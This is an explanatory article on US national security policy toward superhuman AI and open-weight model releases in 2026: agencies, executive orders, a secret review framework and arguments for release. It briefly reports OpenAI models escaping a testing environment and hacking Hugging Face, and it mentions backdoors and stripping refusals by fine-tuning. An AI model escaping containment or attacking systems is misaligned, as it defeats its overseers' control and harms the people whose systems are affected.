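# US national security strategy toward superhuman AI and the release of open-weight models

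## Open weights, superhuman AI and the agencies involved

American national security strategy toward superhuman AI consists of the presidential orders, export rules and testing arrangements that the federal government uses to prepare for AI that may outperform people at most mental work. Much of it dates from 2026. It covers how the armed forces and spy agencies use AI, how companies guard it, and what happens when a model turns out to be good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. An especially hard question to settle has been whether developers may publish their strongest models for anyone in the world to download, after which nobody can recall them.

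### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. Nearly all modern AI uses a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and the weights set how strongly each unit influences the others. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly, example by example, until the network gives good answers. Training is expensive, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can change what it does with some further training.

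Developers share their models to different degrees. Google did not release its Flamingo model. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through its own application, Anthropic let outside programmers send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI also let customers adapt GPT-5 to their needs. All of these are closed models because the developer keeps control of the weights. Any outside users can reach the model only through servers where the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models because anyone may download the weights.

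Officials, journalists and White House documents often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases don't fully fit that term. Open-source software normally comes with permission to use and modify it for nearly any purpose, and a fully open-source model would also come with its training code and data. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and no published training code, so Bengio and colleagues count them as open-weight only. Specialists still disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source. This dispute has limited importance for security, because the weights alone carry the model's abilities. Someone without the training data can't easily retrace how the developer built the model, but can still run and alter it.

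James Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this to copies that other people hold. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

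Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are released. Models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, so further training can remove the refusals. Filters that check questions and answers are separate software, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Developers have begun to use methods that make tampering harder, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues say it is still uncertain how well these methods hold up against real attackers.

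Others can still acquire the abilities of a closed model. Thieves might copy the weights, although no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Distillation requires only a large number of outputs, which a closed model routinely provides to its customers.

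In arguments about a particular release, marginal risk means the harm that the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It is awkward to measure because the result depends on the comparison. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. By Zhang's account, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and roughly level with open-weight models that Chinese companies had already published. The added risk looks small compared with those Chinese models, but large compared with a world in which such knowledge was available only through company servers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still produce a large increase in total.

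### Superhuman AI

Superhuman AI means AI that is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call this "superintelligence". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets a somewhat higher bar, reserving the word for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

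No AI meets the definition of superhuman in December 2026, but in some fields AI is close. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The strongest models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, the landmark in February was a gold-medal performance on problems from a contest for school students, and AI has since solved famous problems that had defeated professionals for generations. These systems still don't qualify as superhuman because they fail at some things that most people find easy. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at a steady pace, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. AI now does a growing share of the research at the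 leading companies, so levelling off looks the least likely, though nobody can say with confidence when AI will become superhuman.

The US government uses these terms more loosely. In November 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "SI-driven uplift", where "uplift" is the extra help a person gets from an AI system. The web page for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) lists "Super intelligence" as a research topic but not artificial intelligence. Because "superintelligence" in an official title often just means AI, it is poor evidence that the government thinks superintelligence exists.

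### Who does what in Washington

The president sets AI policy mainly through executive orders and memoranda. He also chairs the National Security Council, which brings together the cabinet secretaries and intelligence chiefs concerned with defence and foreign affairs. The national security adviser oversees the council's staff and shares responsibility for AI with the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director. In October 2026 President Trump added a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI. Its heads include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump didn't say at the announcement what powers the task force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

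The Department of Commerce matters here because its Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence before they go abroad. These rules cover advanced AI chips but generally not material that anyone can freely obtain, so the government may have difficulty using them to stop a publication.

Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. By late October 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under voluntary agreements, major developers let it examine models before release, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026). A recent partnership with the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a test meant to help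 agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is its closest foreign counterpart.

CAISI has limited capacity for this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in early November, described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. *AP sources* (2026), published by PBS News, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The NIST draft on uplift came out about two weeks after the AP investigation, so publication had not stopped entirely.

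The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026, under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director has also decided which models count as "covered frontier models", the category for which developers may offer the government early access. The director bases this decision on classified tests of hacking ability. A model with alarming knowledge of biology but modest hacking skill would therefore fall outside the category, and CAISI would be responsible for it, if any agency was. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for helping willing companies protect their models from theft and distillation.

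The Department of War (called the Department of Defense until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025) is mainly a customer of private AI companies, and a very large one. It adapts the AI it buys and writes the rules for autonomous weapons. It also includes the NSA. The wider intelligence community, which includes the Central Intelligence Agency and reports to the director of national intelligence, uses AI too and monitors what other countries are building. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) groups these bodies as the "national security enterprise" and directs them to adopt AI faster, including open-source technology. Trump did not address the memorandum to the secretary of commerce, so the department with legal control over exports is somewhat separate from the agencies that will depend on the models.

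The Department of Energy, the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have smaller roles. The Department of Energy contributes its computing facilities, and CISA helps civilian agencies and utilities defend their networks.

In Congress, the armed services committees write the annual defence bill, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. The Senate's intelligence committee held Clayton's confirmation hearing in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls. CAISI is overseen by the House Science Committee, which in June advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to give the centre a basis in law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House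 Science* (2026).

### The competing positions

People who want to influence these agencies tend to start from one of three positions. The release position is that government should not restrict open release, even of the strongest models. The halt position is that development of superhuman AI should stop, by treaty or by law. This would mostly settle the question of release for the most capable models, since there would be no superhuman model to publish. The beat-China position is that every choice, including whether to release weights, should serve an American lead over China. Its supporters can still disagree about release, since one may want American weights kept secret and another may want them used throughout Asia.

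The capability position holds that release should depend on what a given model has been shown able to do. A harmless model could be released immediately, while release would be ruled out for one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Writers often divide the field into three camps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). Its final chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, describes a debate split between "doomers", who call for an indefinite pause, and effective accelerationists, or "e/accs", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner proposes a third position, "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable.

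Nine months later Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper also describes three camps and rejects the strategy of each. The "hands-off" strategy puts no restrictions on developers, chips or models. The "moratorium" strategy halts development, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability. The "monopoly" strategy concentrates work in a single project that aims at lasting dominance, and its best-known version is an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project. The paper's own proposal rests partly on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI.

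| Position | Nearest label in *Situational Awareness* | Nearest label in Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Release | e/accs | hands-off |
| Halt | doomers | moratorium |
| Beat China | AGI realism | monopoly |
| Capability | none | their own "multipolar" strategy, in part |

The matches are rough because both works sort people by their attitude to building superhuman AI, and only the hands-off strategy includes an explicit position on publishing weights. That strategy also rejects mandatory testing and chip export controls, but someone could consistently want both open weights and strict chip controls. Aschenbrenner's e/accs are also an imperfect match, because he accuses them of not really believing in AGI, whereas the release position applies to the strongest models that anyone may ever build.

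"Doomer" describes an expectation as much as a policy, since a person can think catastrophe is likely without wanting a ban. The moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is voluntary, while the halt position includes legally binding bans. A test result triggers the conditional version of their moratorium, as in the capability position, but the moratorium stops development as well as release.

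"Monopoly" and the beat-China position are the worst match, because a government can want to stay ahead of China with a dozen competing companies and no central project, and without seeking permanent control over anyone. AGI realism is closer, but Aschenbrenner combines an American lead with tight security and serious work on safety, and many people who want to beat China would drop one or both. The capability position is closest to the part of the multipolar strategy that would keep terrorists from getting AI that can help make weapons of mass destruction, while allowing technology that mainly helps defenders to spread.

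Each work also names the positions it argues against, so supporters of those positions may not use the same names. Few people who favour a pause, for example, would call themselves doomers.

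## What the US government has decided so far

The US government has so far left American developers free to publish their models' weights. Most of the measures it has adopted since June 2026 apply to the strongest closed models, and it has mainly threatened Chinese companies. Its policy on open weights predates these measures and began with a study under President Biden.

### Open weights before 2026

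In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on communications policy, considered whether the government should limit access to the weights of large general-purpose models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting the weights, monitoring the field while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence and act on it. They would restrict nothing "at this time" but would keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

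NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* acknowledges a weakness in its monitoring approach, which is that evidence good enough to justify a restriction might arise only after developers have released models with the dangerous ability. If a closed model is the first to have that ability, its developer can withdraw it, and the government has some warning before an open-weight model matches it. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so monitoring works well only while closed models are ahead of open-weight ones.

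The Biden administration also excluded published weights from its January 2025 "diffusion rule", which controlled exports of the strongest closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule within months.

The Trump administration then went from tolerating open weights to encouraging them. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) argues that startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments often have sensitive data they can't send to an outside company, and that academics need the weights to run rigorous experiments. Its strategic argument is that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America should have leading ones "founded on American values".

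Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open-sourcing unexpected, because some administration officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

The plan's practical steps were modest. Agencies were to help create a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics could buy it without signing long contracts, and to expand a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data. NTIA was to bring companies together to promote open models among small businesses. None of these steps funded the training of a leading open model. The plan left decisions about releasing models "fundamentally up to the developer", which is still the clearest public statement of federal policy on release.

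### The June executive order

Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a nearly identical version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had phoned him to argue that its 90-day review window would slow American companies against China, according to R&D World. The signed order allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR considered only one other change from the May draft notable, the addition of the secretary of commerce to the officials to consult.

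The order sets up a release in stages. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, and the director of the NSA decides. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The model goes next to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, and then to everyone else. In the text that the White House published, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else gets it.

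The partners' stage creates a defender-first window, when chosen defenders have a model before the public does. A bank or software company can use the model to find and close holes in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. The order also directs the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that coordinates how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

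The order doesn't mention open weights, but it doesn't exclude them either. Every stage of the review comes before general release, so a company planning to publish its weights could go through the same stages as any other. The review would arguably matter more for that company, because no one can change the outcome after publication. The order left the question of open weights to the officials who had 60 days to design the details.

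Participation is voluntary. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, and "publication" presumably includes posting weights online. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that "voluntary" is an incomplete description, given the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review window. On 12 June the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary measures, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until the start of July. By October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* was treating the whole arrangement as licensing in practice.

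### What NSPM-11 means for open models

Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, on 5 June. It replaced Biden's NSM-25, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blamed for burdening the agencies with "ideological mandates" and leaving them dependent on single vendors. Three clauses of NSPM-11 affect open models, though only one mentions them explicitly.

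The clause that mentions open-source AI directs the armed forces and spy agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. This makes them potential customers for open models and gives them a reason to want good ones to exist. The clause doesn't limit "open-source" to American work, although other procurement rules may.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can switch off an AI system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as military operations or testing.

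In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz connect this clause to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

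An open-weight model mostly avoids this problem, because an agency can run it on its own computers without depending on the developer. The clause on control therefore supports open weights more strongly than the clause that mentions open weights does.

The advantage has limits. The memorandum also requires "the most advanced" models without delay, and the most advanced ones are closed. It lets agencies secure control through contracts, so a closed developer can comply by giving up its ability to switch the model off. The Department of War had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Running a model on one's own computers also doesn't prove that it is safe, since whoever trained it could have built in hidden behaviour. The memorandum requires testing for all adopted systems, and a Chinese open-weight model would presumably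 need a lot of testing.

The clause on distillation gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", including from "malicious distillation attacks". The help could include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking a company's own models, staff vetting and better data-centre security. These measures make sense only for models whose developers want to keep them closed, because a company that has published its weights has nothing left to steal. The agencies will therefore help protect closed models while also using open ones where they suit.

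Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum overall, since the Biden version had also stressed human responsibility for military AI. He questioned how the country would gain from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. Nguyen put more weight on the shift of testing from NIST, a civilian body, to the security agencies. He also thought the memorandum left open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a lawful use. That question is more pressing for open-weight models, because a developer has little practical say over what any government does with published weights.

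### The July fight over Chinese models

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and attention turned from American developers to Chinese ones. The model was cheap, and many American businesses considered it nearly as good as the American models they could buy. Some officials wanted to push models like Kimi K3 out of the American market.

They had tried before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on unnamed people close to the administration, described four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

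- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Axios's source expected this to cut off American access to their models in practice.
- The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a public advisory on the dangers of Chinese AI companies, which would have discouraged American firms from using their models without forbidding it.
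- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the security of the models and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials most worried about security had gained influence. Kimi gave them a new opportunity to act. One of Axios's sources doubted that they needed a formal ban, and expected them to discourage the use of Chinese models more gradually through government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations, and public pressure on companies that use the models. Another described a campaign to draw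 attention to possible backdoors, along with support for American open models.

The most prominent opponent was David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser and still advised it from outside. He wrote on X that the leading closed companies, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to get rid of their open-source competitors. He called on the rest of Silicon Valley to oppose the two companies. One of the unnamed sources supported his account, saying that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months.

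That charge is hard to check. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told reporters that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he was speaking only for himself. Sacks's argument doesn't really depend on the charge. A ban on cheap rivals would help OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not they had asked for one, and it would raise costs for the American companies that had built products on Chinese models. But his argument doesn't answer the security worry, because Chinese models might be both good for competition and a risk to the networks they run on.

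The White House had settled on a public position by 24 July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, defended open models and called legitimate distillation a vital part of open innovation. He condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology, and the administration accused Moonshot of doing this to an Anthropic model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft, as reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

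This changed the grounds for acting against a Chinese model. The 2025 proposals treated Chinese open models as dangerous because they came from China. Under the July line, a Chinese company is at fault if it stole, whether or not it published the weights. A Chinese developer that trained its model honestly would not be at fault, however capable or widely used the model became. The line therefore protects open release, but it does little for officials who mainly worry about American hospitals or banks running on Chinese software. That concern persisted, and in November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

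### The August exemption for American open models

The officials designing the voluntary framework finished it at the start of August, by their deadline. On 4 August they previewed it for executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and the details leaked the same day.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt. People familiar with the talks expected the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but said it might not cover SpaceX and Meta. They also thought developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if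 safety concerns surfaced afterwards. OpenAI had recently delayed its newest models while officials finished the work.

Three people familiar with the policy gave Politico the same account of the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the administration was trying to keep powerful AI from creating intolerable security risks without regulating so heavily that America loses to Beijing. They also noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced closed ones.

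The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told the industry at the same meeting that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, says an exempt model could face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

The events of that summer help to explain the focus on closed models. At the end of July OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July, Mitchell reported. The models that had just alarmed Washington were closed, so the framework at least covered the kind of model involved in the latest accident. Politics also favoured the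 exemption. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the week before the meeting, although nothing shows that this led to the exemption.

The White House has kept the framework secret, so nobody outside the government and the companies can check its wording. When officials announced that they had finished it, they wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that there were no plans to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November The Information published *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI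 Testing Framework*, and the text has not been made public since.

It is fairly certain that the exemption exists, since three news organisations reported it and their accounts don't conflict. Its exact scope is unknown. For example, a company might sell access to a model through its own servers for six months and then publish the weights. No public account makes clear whether that model would count as open or closed on the day it is due for testing.

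Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document keeps changing. Critics from both parties were not persuaded. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the tests might need to be classified, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the White House was hiding a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

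### A technology list and a task force

Later in August the White House published a National Security Science and Technology Strategy, as the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act requires. It names 15 critical technology areas in which the United States intends to lead. One of them is AI and autonomy, whose 12 subfields don't include open-weight AI. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the 24-page document never mentions open weights or open-source software, although its list includes cryptocurrency and brain-computer interfaces.

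The omission has limited significance. The subfields are kinds of technology, such as sensor fusion, planning and robotics, while open release is a way of distributing a model. The strategy also calls its lists "not comprehensive", and the White House science office still has to produce a separate plan for AI. Nor does the omission restrict anyone. Still, the Action Plan had said a year earlier that open models have geostrategic value, and officials evidently saw no need to repeat this in a strategy for national security technology.

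The Super Intelligence Force followed in October, with Clayton as chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Other reported members include the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The force has 120 days to work out how much responsibility the federal government should take for AI development, what existing law covers, and what Congress should do.

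The Super Intelligence Force has little immediate power. No statute gives it authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By mid-October it had begun work and was telling AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If its 120-day clock started then, it ends in mid-February 2027.

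The task force is also meant to implement an "Accord on Super Intelligence" between the White House and six leading developers. Under this plan, Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. This could matter a good deal to open developers, because if the largest companies write the standards, they might include rules that only a closed model can meet, such as a duty to monitor users or cut off a dangerous customer. Nguyen, the former NSA official, included the security of open-weight models among the priorities he proposed for the task force.

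Clayton's public remarks so far have mostly been about speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, and he argued that the country could deal with the other risks better if it were first. Shortly before the force took shape, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the government to arrange an industry-wide slowdown, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said they agreed. Yildirim reported that Trump dismissed such calls as a conspiracy to let China get ahead.

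### Why closed models face more checks than open ones

As a result, the American models that the government checks most carefully before release are the ones it has most control over afterward. A developer can take a closed model offline if something goes wrong, as Anthropic had to in June. American open-weight models are released without a review, even though nobody can take them back. The government can test an open model once it is public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then it can only warn people about any problems it finds.

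Officials apply something close to the capability position to closed models and the release position to American open ones. The halt position has had no visible influence. Beating China has been a reason for nearly every government action, from shortening the review in May to threatening Moonshot in July.

The framework is secret, so the government has not publicly explained the exemption, but the administration's other statements suggest its reasons. Officials want American open models to spread before Chinese ones become the standard, and a review adds delay and uncertainty. It could burden a startup or a university more than Google, which has lawyers and staff with security clearances. Officials around the president also share Sacks's suspicion that the largest developers of closed models would welcome regulation that eliminated their open competitors.

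The lag behind closed models is a weak reason to exempt open ones, because an open model that can't hack at a state-of-the-art level would already fall below the framework's threshold. The exemption changes the outcome only for open models that reach the threshold, and those are the ones for which a review would be most useful. It does spare developers of weaker models from having to ask whether they are covered, but officials could do that without exempting more capable ones, by publishing a clear threshold or promising a quick answer.

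Cloud Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column in the Japanese technology press, called this a strange place to draw the line. It also gives a company with a model near the threshold an incentive to publish the weights, since doing so could avoid the review. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this because they make their money by selling access, but a company that makes its money from chips or advertising might be more willing.

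Officials have said they could extend the framework if open models improve, which is more or less what NTIA recommended in 2024. The problem NTIA identified would remain, because an extension would apply to the next model, and the one that prompted it would already be on thousands of computers.

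## The case for releasing everything

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the closest thing the release position has to a founding document. Twenty-five companies and organisations published the three-page letter on 24 July, eleven days before officials previewed the exemption for American open models. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help startups and researchers get computing power, datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrower laws against using it to steal.

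### The July letter and its signers

The letter's first signers included chipmakers, server vendors, software companies and venture funds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), all the model developers among them, such as Meta and the French company Mistral, already published weights. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although both keep their best models closed. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signers by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

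The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' models, and that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter doesn't mention superhuman AI or biological weapons, and the word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. That vagueness probably helped attract so many signatures.

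Commercial interest explains some of the support. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "free AI should be great for chips" (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). OpenAI's motives are less obvious. The day before the letter came out, Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic would gain if open rivals disappeared. Since nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake, the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

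### What Sacks, Huang and Andreessen Horowitz want

Sacks calls his approach "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may build and sell new things without asking the government first, and the government deals with particular harms as they appear. In objecting to a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, he wrote that this was "how America won the internet", and that the country could win in AI the same way "while addressing risks in a targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. By September, Sacks was saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

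Sacks also opposes treating Chinese open models as stolen goods. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him warning that this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He cited two American companies, Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, that had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. In his view, a model that Americans have modified and run on their own computers is no longer Chinese in any way that matters.

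Huang goes further than Sacks in dismissing the danger. He called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), and urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction". He also thinks Anthropic should offer everyone Claude Mythos, the hacking-capable model that it restricted to selected organisations, but "as a service", which would leave the weights on Anthropic's servers. In his first post on X, which shared the July letter, he said that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. Huang resigned in November. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, saying that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

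The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the original signers, has the most detailed legal programme. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, want the law to punish people who use a model harmfully and to leave the developer alone. They would "ban the bans", and they warn about rules that amount to bans in practice. A law that made developers revoke a user's licence, for example, would rule out open release, because open-source licences can't be revoked. They make a similar complaint about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Ben Brooks, then at the image-model company Stability AI, compared this requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

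These holders mostly rely on the same four arguments, and the arguments are not equally good.

### Open models spread power

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it, for what, and at what price. If AI comes to do much of the world's work, a few companies with that control could have great power over everyone else. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that open weights could determine whether people enter that future as "free yeomen" (small farmers who owned their land) or "corporate serfs". He is neutral about open weights overall but thinks this is a serious point in their favour.

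Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the political worry that a handful of dominant companies could shape regulation to keep newcomers out. Governments can also restrict access to AI through a small number of companies. The Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic took two models offline worldwide for 18 days, and R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes this as the government finding a "kill switch". The government couldn't have done the same to a model that thousands of organisations already had on their own machines.

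Open models seem to limit what closed developers can charge. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion.

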